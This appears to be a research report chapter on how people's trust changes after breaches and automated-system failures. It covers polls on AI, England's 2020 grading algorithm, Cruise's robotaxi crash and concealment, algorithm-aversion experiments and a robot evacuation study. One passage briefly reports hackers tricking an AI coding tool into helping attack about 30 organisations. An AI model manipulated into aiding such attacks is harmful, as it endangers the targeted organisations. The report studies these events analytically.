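Data breaches are much more common than attacks on AI systems, so the evidence on how people react to them is better. In 2016 Lillian Ablon and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, a national survey of American adults. About a quarter remembered being notified of a breach in the past year. Only 11 percent of those affected said they had stopped dealing with the company, and 77 percent were highly satisfied with how it had responded.

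Ramkumar Janakiraman, Joon Ho Lim and Rishika Rishika (2018) studied a retailer that had lost payment data through one of its sales channels. In *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior*, they tracked customers through purchase records, which are more reliable than memories. Spending fell significantly among customers whose data had leaked, compared with other customers, but many of those affected moved their purchases to the retailer's other channels, which the breach had not touched. The most loyal customers changed their spending the least.

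These shoppers distrusted one payment method more than the shop itself, much as the juice-plant operators' distrust of one pump did not spread to separate equipment. Yang's model of trust would also predict the loyal customers' smaller reaction, though they may have reacted less because they had fewer alternatives they liked.

Researchers know less about how long the changes last. The American retailer Target announced in December 2013 that hackers had stolen data on about 40 million payment cards. Its comparable sales, which leave out newly opened stores, fell by 2.5 percent that quarter, were roughly flat by the middle of 2014 and were growing again by the autumn. This suggests the damage lasted about half a year, although a hard winter and heavy discounting by other shops also affected the figures.

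A breach can change how people use a service even if they stay. In *When the Data Are Out*, Dana Turjeman and Fred Feinberg studied how users of a website for extramarital affairs behaved after hackers stole their data. In the three weeks after the breach was announced, paying users searched and messaged less, and many more of them deleted photographs. The data ended there, so the study cannot show whether users returned to their old habits. If people respond to a hacked chatbot the same way, they might keep using it but stop telling it anything private, and a count of users would not show the change.

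### How hacking ranks among people's worries

In recent polls, Americans have been more negative than positive about AI, and few pollsters have asked them about attacks. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited participants at random. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to, which can be badly wrong.

| Survey, all from 2026 | Dates | Adults | Negative answers | Positive answers |
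|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm | 34% expect more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Nearly 40% say more harm than good | 9% say more good than harm |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 42% expect a negative effect on the country | 17% expect a positive effect |
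| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% say "extremely bad" for society | 2% say "extremely good" |

The Ipsos row gives only the most extreme answers. Much of the variation between the other rows comes from wording, because people often choose a neutral answer when the survey offers one.

All five surveys ended before the Binance theft, the last one by 16 days. Roser published the comparison in mid-November, when the theft was still in the news, so a reader could easily have mistaken the results for a reaction to it.

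People rate hacking among their top concerns when researchers list the possible risks of AI and ask about each one. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues (2023) did this in 17 countries for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG. Cybersecurity was people's first or second concern in every country, ahead of misuse, job losses and errors in most of them, and bias came last.

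People are less likely to bring up hacking unprompted. In a late 2021 survey for *How Americans think about artificial intelligence*, Pew Research Center asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why in their own words. Nineteen percent mentioned lost jobs, 16 percent surveillance, hacking or digital privacy, 12 percent a loss of human connection, and 8 percent AI becoming too powerful. Because the 16 percent combines hacking with surveillance and privacy, fewer people than that probably had an attack in mind.

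Both results can be true. Nearly everyone agrees that hacking is a risk when a researcher suggests it, but most people don't bring it to mind on their own when they think about AI. The prompted question is also broad, so a person worried about "cybersecurity" may be imagining criminals who use AI to write scam emails, or a leak of chat records, rather than someone tampering with a model.

In more recent surveys, people worry most about jobs. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported in August 2026 that losing work to AI was still the main fear. According to Semafor, nearly eight in ten adults in the Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and only 6 percent expected it to add any. Many people also worry about losing control of AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac survey, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned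 that future AI could threaten human survival.

Distrust of the companies is just as widespread. Only 27 percent of adults in the Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States in which people also distrusted the technology executives who promote AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 percent of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who already trust the companies so little may not lose much more trust when one of them is attacked, and they may be quick to blame the company, as participants in the car experiments were.

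Unfavourable opinions have not stopped people from using AI. Landymore, in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, reports a Pew survey in which only 16 percent expected AI to have a positive effect, although Americans were using chatbots more than ever. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more afraid of what AI will bring. Gillespie and Lockey's 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries found that 66 percent used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it.

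Even if an attack makes people more concerned about AI, that concern seems only weakly linked to lower reliance at the national level. Concern about AI has grown for years, but so has use, perhaps because people find chatbots useful, because their employers expect them to use AI, or because they worry about AI's effects on society rather than about the answers they get.

### Why a trend cannot isolate one attack

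Pew Research Center has asked Americans almost the same question every year since 2021, and *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports the results.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
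| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came between the December 2022 and summer 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and its sudden popularity is a much more likely cause than any attack. In the three years since, the share has stayed between 50 and 52 percent while security researchers and criminals repeatedly broke into AI products.

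In November 2025, between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers had tricked its coding tool into helping them target about 30 organisations. Anthropic believed the hackers were working for the Chinese state, and the attack was well publicised. Concern rose by two points between the surveys, which could easily be chance.

Gallup asked the same question before and after the attack, and its results differ from Pew's. The share of adults who said AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent in May 2026. A reader could conclude from Gallup's figures alone that the attack turned people against AI, or from Pew's alone that it had little effect on opinion. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults, who had also become more sceptical about what AI would do to jobs. Worries about work seem a likelier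 cause than the attack, since a hack of a coding tool would hardly explain why young adults changed their minds more than older adults did.

Even if nothing else had happened that year, a survey of Pew's size could miss a real effect. If half the public heard of an attack, and one in twenty of those people became more concerned than excited as a result, the national figure would rise by 2.5 points, or more than six million American adults. But two surveys of 3,488 people can differ by about 2.3 points through chance alone, and by roughly three points once the samples are weighted to resemble the population.

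Surveys taken close to an event are more informative. The American Automobile Association (AAA) found in late 2017 that 63 percent of US drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and by the AAA's next survey in April, the share had risen to 73 percent. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot also died in a crash that March, so the surveys cannot isolate the effect of the Uber crash. No comparable pair of surveys seems to exist for an attack on an AI system.

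Asking about AI in general makes it even harder to tell whether an attack changed public opinion. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) appeared a week after the Binance theft, but people could answer it with their jobs, their children's homework or the price of electricity in mind. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) had already reported growing concern in September, before the theft. It also found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Because opinion was already shifting and differed by party, a more negative answer in November would not have shown that the theft was the cause.

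Political scientists have a better method for studying events that nobody can predict. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) explains how to use a survey that happens to be under way when the event occurs. Researchers compare people who answered in the days before with people who answered in the days after. Because the two groups answered only days apart, gradual change matters much less, but researchers still have to check that the later respondents aren't a different sort of person and that no other big story broke in the same week.

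For an attack like the one on Binance, such a survey would need to ask about trust in AI separately from trust in the company. It would also need a quiz like the one in Düsseldorf, to find out who had heard of the attack and whether they thought AI was used to carry it out or was its target. Pollsters can't predict when a theft will happen, but they could run a small survey every week so that one is already under way when the next theft occurs. Interviewing the same people again six months later would show whether any loss of trust lasted longer than the news coverage.

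## Trust lost with no attacker: England's exam grades and Cruise's robotaxis

People can also lose trust in an automated system that nobody has attacked. In August 2020, pupils in England protested against a statistical model that had set their exam grades, and the government abandoned it within days. The model had worked as its designers intended. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The car had malfunctioned, and regulators also accused Cruise of failing to tell them about the dragging.

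### How the model set grades

A-levels are the exams that most English university applicants take at 18, with grades from A* down to E, and U for a fail. The government cancelled them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got in each subject and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers tend to be better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades. Except in small classes, the model therefore used the ranking and ignored the estimated grades. It worked in four steps:

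1. Take the school's results in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Adjust them if this year's pupils did better or worse than earlier pupils in their GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16.
3. Hand out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. Adjust the grade boundaries nationally, so that results across the country come close to those expected for the subject.

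The second step uses a formula for the share of pupils who should get a given grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Ofqual illustrates it with a school that has 35 pupils in a subject this year and had 89 over the previous three years. For grade A, the terms are:

- c is the share of the earlier pupils who got an A or better, which is 17 out of 89, or 19.1 percent.
- q is the share of this year's pupils who would do so if they progressed from their GCSEs at the national rate, which is 22.5 percent.
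- p is the same prediction for the earlier pupils, which is 18.8 percent.
- r is the share of pupils whose GCSE results are on record, in whichever of the two groups it is lower. Here it is 0.89.

P is therefore 19.1 + 0.89 × (22.5 − 18.8), or 22.4 percent. That is 7.8 of the 35 pupils, so the school gets eight grades of A or A*.

If teachers estimated an A for the pupil in ninth place, the model would still give her a B. If just two more of the 89 earlier pupils had got an A, the school would have had nine such grades this year and she would have received one. The fourth step could still raise her to an A, because the model places her more than nine tenths of the way from the B boundary to the A boundary, and a slightly lower national boundary for an A would be enough. The pupil in 35th place gets a U, whatever the teachers estimated, because about 4 percent of the earlier pupils failed.

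Ofqual used a different rule for small classes, because a handful of past results is a poor guide to how the next few pupils will do. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry in the earlier years, an average that leans towards the smaller number. Pupils got their teachers' grades if this figure was below 5 and the model's grades if it was above 15. In between, Ofqual blended the two. A school with six pupils this year and 18 in the earlier years has a harmonic mean of 9, so the teachers' grades counted for 60 percent and the model's for 40 percent.

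This rule helped pupils in small classes, because teachers' estimates were generally generous. In Latin, where 72 percent of schools had classes that small, the share of grades at A or better was 19.7 percentage points above Ofqual's prediction. In maths, where 9 percent of schools did, it was 0.4 points above.

### Protest and withdrawal

When results came out on 13 August, 39.1 percent of A-level grades were below the teachers' estimates. Most were one grade lower, but about 25,000 were at least two grades lower. Only 2.2 percent were higher.

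Students protested in the streets, and the government reversed its policy within days, according to The Independent's *'Worst-case scenario'*. The decision to award teachers' grades came on 17 August (Ofqual, *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020), and pupils whose calculated grade was higher could keep it (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm".

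A more accurate model would have resolved only some of the protesters' complaints. One complaint was that the model gave individual pupils the wrong grades. Ofqual had tested it on 2019 data, leaving out schools with fewer than ten pupils in a subject. In 51 of 55 subjects, more than 90 percent of its grades were within one grade of the real result. Ofqual considered its accuracy broadly comparable to that of ordinary exam marking. But the within-one-grade measure counts a B as a success for a pupil who earned an A, and a pupil can lose a university place over one grade. Ofqual also assumed in these tests that teachers had ranked every pupil correctly.

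People also complained that the grades were unfair to some types of school. The share of grades at A or better rose by 4.7 points in private schools, from 43.9 to 48.6 percent, compared with 2.0 points in comprehensive schools and 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges. Private schools probably gained from having more small classes. Relative to their 2019 results, comprehensives gained almost as much as private schools (10 percent compared with 11), so the colleges had the strongest grievance.

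*A-level results* (Elbanna and Engesmo, 2020) describes protests over bias against students from poorer backgrounds, and notes that the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, admitted "significant inconsistencies". Ofqual denied any bias. It had compared the results of different social and ethnic groups with earlier years and found no evidence that the process had disadvantaged any group.

That comparison can't show whether the model was fair to an exceptional pupil at a school with weak past results. If nobody there had got an A* in three years, and this year's pupils had GCSE results similar to those of earlier pupils, the formula predicted no A*s. The best pupil could then have got one only through the national adjustment. Even if few pupils were in this position, many more could see that their grades depended on how earlier pupils at their school had done.

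Pupils also had no usable appeal. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), pupils could not challenge their teachers' estimate or ranking, but a school could appeal if the exam board had used the wrong data or if the school's past results were an unusually poor guide to that year's. Two days before the results, Williamson promised that pupils could also appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. The ninth pupil in the example could sit a real exam in the autumn, but by then the university term would have begun.

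We can't tell from the exam row whether a better way to appeal would have preserved trust, but research on fair procedures suggests it might have helped. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students judged a decision fairer if they could comment on it, even when the experimenter had already decided. They judged it fairer still if their comments could change the result.

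### Ofqual's defence

Ofqual mainly argued that teachers' grades would have raised results implausibly fast. The share of grades at A* would have risen from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or better from 51.1 to 65 percent. Under the model, the share at A or better rose by 2.4 percentage points. Almost all teachers interviewed said they had estimated how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using the estimates unadjusted would have penalised pupils with stricter teachers.

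This is a strong argument for some kind of adjustment. The government had also told Ofqual to keep results similar to those of previous years. In September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said Ofqual had first advised holding socially distanced exams, as Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair* reports. He thought a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. He told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe the public would ever accept the system, according to BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*.

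Taylor had an interest in saying that nobody could have done better, but the complaints partly support him. Ofqual built the model to keep grades comparable between schools and years, while pupils wanted to be judged on their own work. In Lee and See's terms, pupils could reject the model's process and purpose however well it performed on average. A more accurate formula would still have based the ninth pupil's grade mainly on other people's exams.

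### A poll taken after the row

YouGov surveyed 2,076 British adults between 28 August and 1 September 2020 for BCS, a professional body for computing. BCS's *The public don't trust computer algorithms to make decisions about them* reports that 53 percent had no faith in any organisation to use algorithms to make judgements about them. Only 7 percent trusted the education sector to do so. *Survey finds low public faith in police use of algorithms* (Thompson, 2020) puts the figure for the police and technology companies at 11 percent each.

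Bill Mitchell, BCS's policy director, later said that the exam model had caused a loss of public trust in "the very idea of an algorithm" judging people, Wired-Gov reports. The poll can't show that trust fell, because BCS published no earlier figures, and people may have distrusted police algorithms just as much in July.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Respondents first read a description of algorithms, according to Research Live's *Most UK adults do not trust algorithms*. A description that The Voice printed with the results mentions public concern about the exam model's accuracy and fairness. If respondents saw this text, it reminded them of the row just before they answered the question about trust.

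Sixteen percent of people aged 18 to 24 trusted the use of algorithms in education, a higher share than among everyone else, although this age group was the closest to the pupils affected. Their trust may have started higher and fallen further, so the figure doesn't show that the row had no effect on it.

The public's distrust of this model is much better documented than any wider loss of trust in algorithms. The government also stopped relying on the model. When ministers cancelled exams again in 2021, they had teachers set the grades and promised not to use an algorithm.

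### The San Francisco crash

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise said the car had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. Engineers at the consulting firm Exponent found that it had also failed to recognise that it was already in the kerbside lane. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car briefly detected the woman's legs but did not identify or track her, and reached 7.7 mph while she was underneath.

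Early news reports left out the Nissan and suggested that the robotaxi had caused the accident. Cruise's executives felt "under siege", one of them wrote that night. They had some reason to fear that people would judge the car harshly. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments on how people assign blame after accidents. The first, from *The Blame Game*, put human and computer drivers in the same six traffic incidents. Both kinds of driver had impeccable safety records and acted identically.

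When the incidents ended in accidents rather than near misses, people blamed the computer more than the human driver in five of the six. In the sixth, pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, and people blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues suspected that participants expected a person, but not a computer, to foresee that passengers might cross.

They tested this on another 200 people by changing how much warning the driver had. In one version, a pedestrian faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In the other, the pedestrian faced away and stepped backwards into the road. As predicted, people blamed the human more when there were clear warning signs, and the computer more when there were not. The effect was small (p = 0.032). Trust never reversed in the same way, and people trusted the human driver more even after the bus accident.

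In these experiments, the evidence for lower trust in computer drivers was stronger than the evidence for greater blame. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the first experiment over all six incidents, the difference in blame could have been due to chance (p = 0.075), but the difference in trust was clear (p < 0.001).

Trust in the computer after an accident also correlated strongly with participants' earlier opinions of self-driving cars, at about 0.6. For human drivers, the equivalent correlations were below 0.3. Participants seem to have judged the human driver mainly as an individual and the computer partly as an example of self-driving cars in general, which would make one company's crash more likely to reduce trust in its rivals.

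The first collision in San Francisco was sudden, so on these results people would tend to blame the robotaxi more than a human driver in the same position. Cruise therefore had good reason to tell the public about the Nissan, but it had nothing to do with the robotaxi driving on with a woman underneath it.

### What Cruise left out

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company had disclosed. Its review, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Some of them gave the briefings. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself", so they didn't mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections disrupted the video in several meetings.

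| Audience | What Cruise showed, by its staff's account | How the audience could learn of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A clip that ended just before the robotaxi hit the woman | Not from Cruise |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | The full video over a poor connection, with a copy sent within hours | By spotting it in the video |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The full video, although the DMV said the video it saw left out the dragging | From another agency, according to the DMV |
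| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Nothing, because the CPUC declined an offer to see the video | Not from Cruise's first contact |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, with no connection problems | Cruise discussed it with them |

Just after midnight, Cruise's communications team had also drafted a statement telling reporters that the car stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Nobody on the team knew then that this was false. But even after company officials had seen the full video, they did not correct what they had told the media and the public, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

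The review blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure, as Fortune (2024) reports, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Cruise and GM commissioned the review, so it is not an independent verdict. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators, and they couldn't determine which video the DMV had seen.

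In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Its written report to NHTSA had left out the dragging, an omission that a bad internet connection can't explain.

### The crash and the concealment

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's permit, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024), and the company stopped driverless operations across the United States. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

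Cruise's concealment was only part of the reason for the suspension. The DMV gave two main reasons: the cars were not safe for public use, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency, so it would have discovered the dangerous behaviour and Cruise's silence about it at about the same time. Even if Cruise had been fully candid, it might still have had to take its cars off the road until it had repaired the software.

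The fines are easier to attribute. Besides the criminal fine, Cruise paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and $112,500 to settle with the CPUC, all for how it had reported the crash. The recall dealt with the malfunction itself, and Cruise could carry it out with a software update.

An update could not restore the regulators' confidence in what the company told them. Regulators depend on operators for video and data that only the operators hold, so a company that leaves out the worst part of one accident gives them reason to doubt its other reports. In Lee and See's scheme, this distrust concerns purpose, because the regulators doubt whether the company would put safety ahead of its reputation. In the Vehicle X experiments, too, a company's conduct after an attack affected trust in the company more than trust in its car.

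In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi service after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the shutdown isn't a clean measure of lost trust either. But the suspension had kept Cruise from carrying paying passengers for over a year while its main rival, Waymo, expanded.

### Regulators, passengers and the public

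Cruise apologised for "breaching the trust of our regulators, the media, and the public", according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Regulators lost trust in Cruise, since they acted on it. Their distrust didn't extend to Waymo, which kept its permits, and in March 2024 the CPUC allowed it to expand its paid service to Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Bay Area.

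There is much less sign that the public lost trust in self-driving cars. In the American Automobile Association's annual survey, 68 percent of US drivers were afraid of fully self-driving cars in January 2023 and 66 percent in January 2024, three months after the crash. The survey could have missed a loss of trust in San Francisco, because it was national and many respondents may never have heard of Cruise. Cruise had also withdrawn its cars, so no one could tell from ridership whether its passengers still trusted it.

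Riders could still use Waymo, whose service grew from about 10,000 paid trips a week in spring 2023 to more than 100,000 by August 2024. Much of that growth came from Waymo adding cars and opening to more people, and some riders may have trusted it less than before. But many people were still willing to ride in a car with no driver.

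## A forecasting model people dropped and a robot people followed

People who see a machine fail may abandon it even though it is still better than the alternative, or keep following it despite good reason to hesitate. Experiments have produced both reactions. Many people refused to bet on a statistical model after seeing its errors, although most of them had also seen it beat a human. In a staged fire, people followed a robot they had seen get lost minutes earlier. Nobody attacked either machine, but a visible attack would also leave users deciding what to do about a machine they had just seen fail.

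### Betting on a model or on a person

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) paid people to forecast real outcomes. In three of the five studies, participants played an admissions officer for a business degree. They read facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated the student's eventual percentile among classmates. In the other two studies, they ranked American states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

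Before making the forecasts that counted, participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. The human was usually the participant, but in Study 4 it was a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. In every study except Study 2, the researchers had first randomly assigned participants to one of four groups.

| Group | What participants saw before choosing |
|---|---|
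| Control | No forecasts |
| Human | The human's forecasts and the true results |
| Model | The model's forecasts and the true results |
| Model and human | Both sets of forecasts and the true results |

The model forecast better than people did in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's for the students, and 90 to 97 percent larger for the airline passengers. But in Study 1 the model still missed a student's true percentile by about 22 points on average, so anyone who watched it make 15 forecasts saw some bad ones.

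Most people who had watched the model chose the human. Based on the statistical tests, people in Study 1 who had seen both forecasters were roughly 40 percentage points less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it. The gap was about 23 points in Study 4, and 13 and 15 points in the airline studies.

Of the 741 people who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. Even those 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.111). Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

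Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Participants also thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may see the model's errors as permanent and their own as correctable.

### A more accurate opinion and a worse choice

After Study 1, participants estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. The true figures in the table follow from the average bonuses.

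| Forecasts within five percentiles | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 18% | 14% |
| Estimate by people who saw no forecasts | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who saw only their own | 48% | 27% |
| Estimate by people who saw only the model's | 28% | 33% |
| Estimate by people who saw both | 37% | 32% |

After people watched the model, their estimates of its performance became more accurate, falling from 47 percent to 28 or 37 percent, which was still too high. But they also believed that their own forecasts were about twice as good as they were. They were comparing the model with themselves, much as the plant operators weighed trust in a controller against confidence in their own skill, so a more accurate view of the model could lead them to a worse choice.

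Confidence doesn't explain the whole effect. People who had seen both forecasters rated the model slightly above themselves, but most still bet on themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Study 1 participants also gave their estimates after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

Participants in Study 1 lost a modest amount of money by choosing their own forecasts over the model's. The study paid $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles. The model would have earned a participant $1.78 on average, and their own forecasts $1.38, so choosing their own cost them 40 cents, or 22 percent of the bonus the model would have earned. If watching both forecasters led 40 more people in every hundred to choose themselves, the hundred together lost $16 of the $178 that the model would have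 earned them, or about 9 percent.

Each wrong choice cost more in the airline task. A perfect forecast paid $1, minus 15 cents for each rank of error. Typically, the model was off by about four ranks, earning 40 cents, and people were off by about eight, earning nothing. In the larger airline study, people earned an average bonus of 49 cents with the model and 30 cents without it.

Few participants could have learned this from their own winnings. In Study 1, the gap between the two bonuses had a standard deviation of $1.52, almost four times the average gap, so many people who bet on themselves would have come out ahead by luck. An employee who abandons a good model may also have a run of successes and conclude that the decision was right.

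Later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggests another motive. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people tolerate the greater spread of human forecasts because it gives them a better chance of a very accurate forecast. This explanation fits poorly with the 2015 studies, where people in every group asked thought the model was more likely than they were to produce a perfect forecast. The motive may matter more in tasks where nobody expects the model to be exactly right.

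### A little control over the forecast

People accept an imperfect model more readily if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016, published in a journal in 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast students' scores on a maths test. In one study, 47 percent chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. About 70 percent chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, and the size of the limit made little difference. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the model.

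Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles does little when it is off by 20. People seem to value having some say in the result more than being able to correct a serious error. A company could win customers back to a sound model by letting them make small adjustments, but this would work just as well for a model that an attacker still controlled.

Stated trust can fall even when people are able to correct errors. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, people wore a robotic device that helped them grip objects. They recovered from most of its errors, and their completion times did not change significantly, but they said they trusted the device significantly less afterwards. They had little opportunity to show whether they would stop wearing it.

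### A robot that lost its way

Paul Robinette and colleagues expected people to abandon an unreliable robot too. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), each volunteer followed a robot to a meeting room in a university building. The robot guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment competently and led the other half by a roundabout route. On that route, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A hidden researcher was controlling the robot.

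The volunteers did not know an emergency was coming. While they were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red, pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which was marked with exit signs.

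All 26 people counted followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, and that two of the four left out of the count had stayed in the room. If those two should be included, 26 of 28 people followed the robot.

The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. In some trials the robot stopped on the way to the room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In others it pointed towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Of the six people sent that way, two followed its directions, two waited beside it and two left the way they had come in. R&D World (2016) reports that, of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit.

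*Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by the study's co-author, Wagner, reports that the volunteers said afterwards they had trusted the robot and rated the emergency low for realism. Few had noticed the exit sign, because they were concentrating on the robot, so most of them probably didn't compare the robot with the sign. A bright, moving guide can distract people from the evidence that would have let them do without it.

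Everyone who saw the robot get lost still followed it, but that group had only 13 people, so the result is less certain than it sounds. If a quarter of the public would refuse to follow such a robot, there would still be about a 2 percent chance that all 13 people in a group followed it. The experiment also can't show that the error left trust unchanged, because trust may have fallen a good deal without falling far enough for anyone to refuse to follow.

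It is also debatable whether the 26 people trusted the robot too much. The smoke was in the hallway they had used to enter, so the familiar way out probably looked dangerous, and the robot was pointing to a real exit. Following it was a reasonable risk for someone who didn't know the building. The six people sent towards the dark room are better evidence of overtrust, because they could see that the advice was bad, but six is a very small group.

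### Whether people trusted the robot or the experimenters

The volunteers knew that they were in a university study, and someone had told them to follow the robot. A commenter on the blog post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) suggested that the robot had stood in for that person. Robinette and his co-authors considered similar explanations. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they thought that people might have known they were safe, been polite, or believed that they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment.

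Another reader pointed out that the machine had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Leading people to a meeting was not its main job, so failing at that didn't necessarily mean it would fail in a fire. In Lee and See's terms, the volunteers may have had highly specific trust. But finding a room and finding an exit both depend on knowing where you are in the building, so the earlier error should still have reduced their trust somewhat.

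A study by Booth and colleagues avoids part of the problem, because the people in it did not know they were in an experiment. A robot asked students to let it through a secure door soon after they had received a security warning. According to Wagner's slides, 80 percent opened the door when the robot had an excuse for entering. Fifteen people said in interviews that they had thought about a possible bomb, and 13 of them had let the robot in anyway.

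These students had no experimenter to obey, although they may have assumed that someone at the university was responsible for the robot. They had not seen the robot make a mistake, so the study doesn't test whether trust survives an error. The study does show how an attacker might exploit people's trust in robots by sending one to the door, without hacking anything.

Robinette's earlier simulations gave the opposite result from the experiment in a real building. In Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, people steered through an on-screen office maze and could choose a robot guide in each of two rounds. After the robot performed poorly, 53 percent reported less trust when a bonus was at stake, and 50 percent in a simulated emergency. Reported trust correlated closely with their decisions to use the robot (0.745).

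That is far above the average of 0.15 that Patton found between trust and use. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the survey question was about whether people had trusted the robot when they made that particular choice. People tend to give answers consistent with a decision they have just made, whereas people with the same general rating of trust can make many different decisions.

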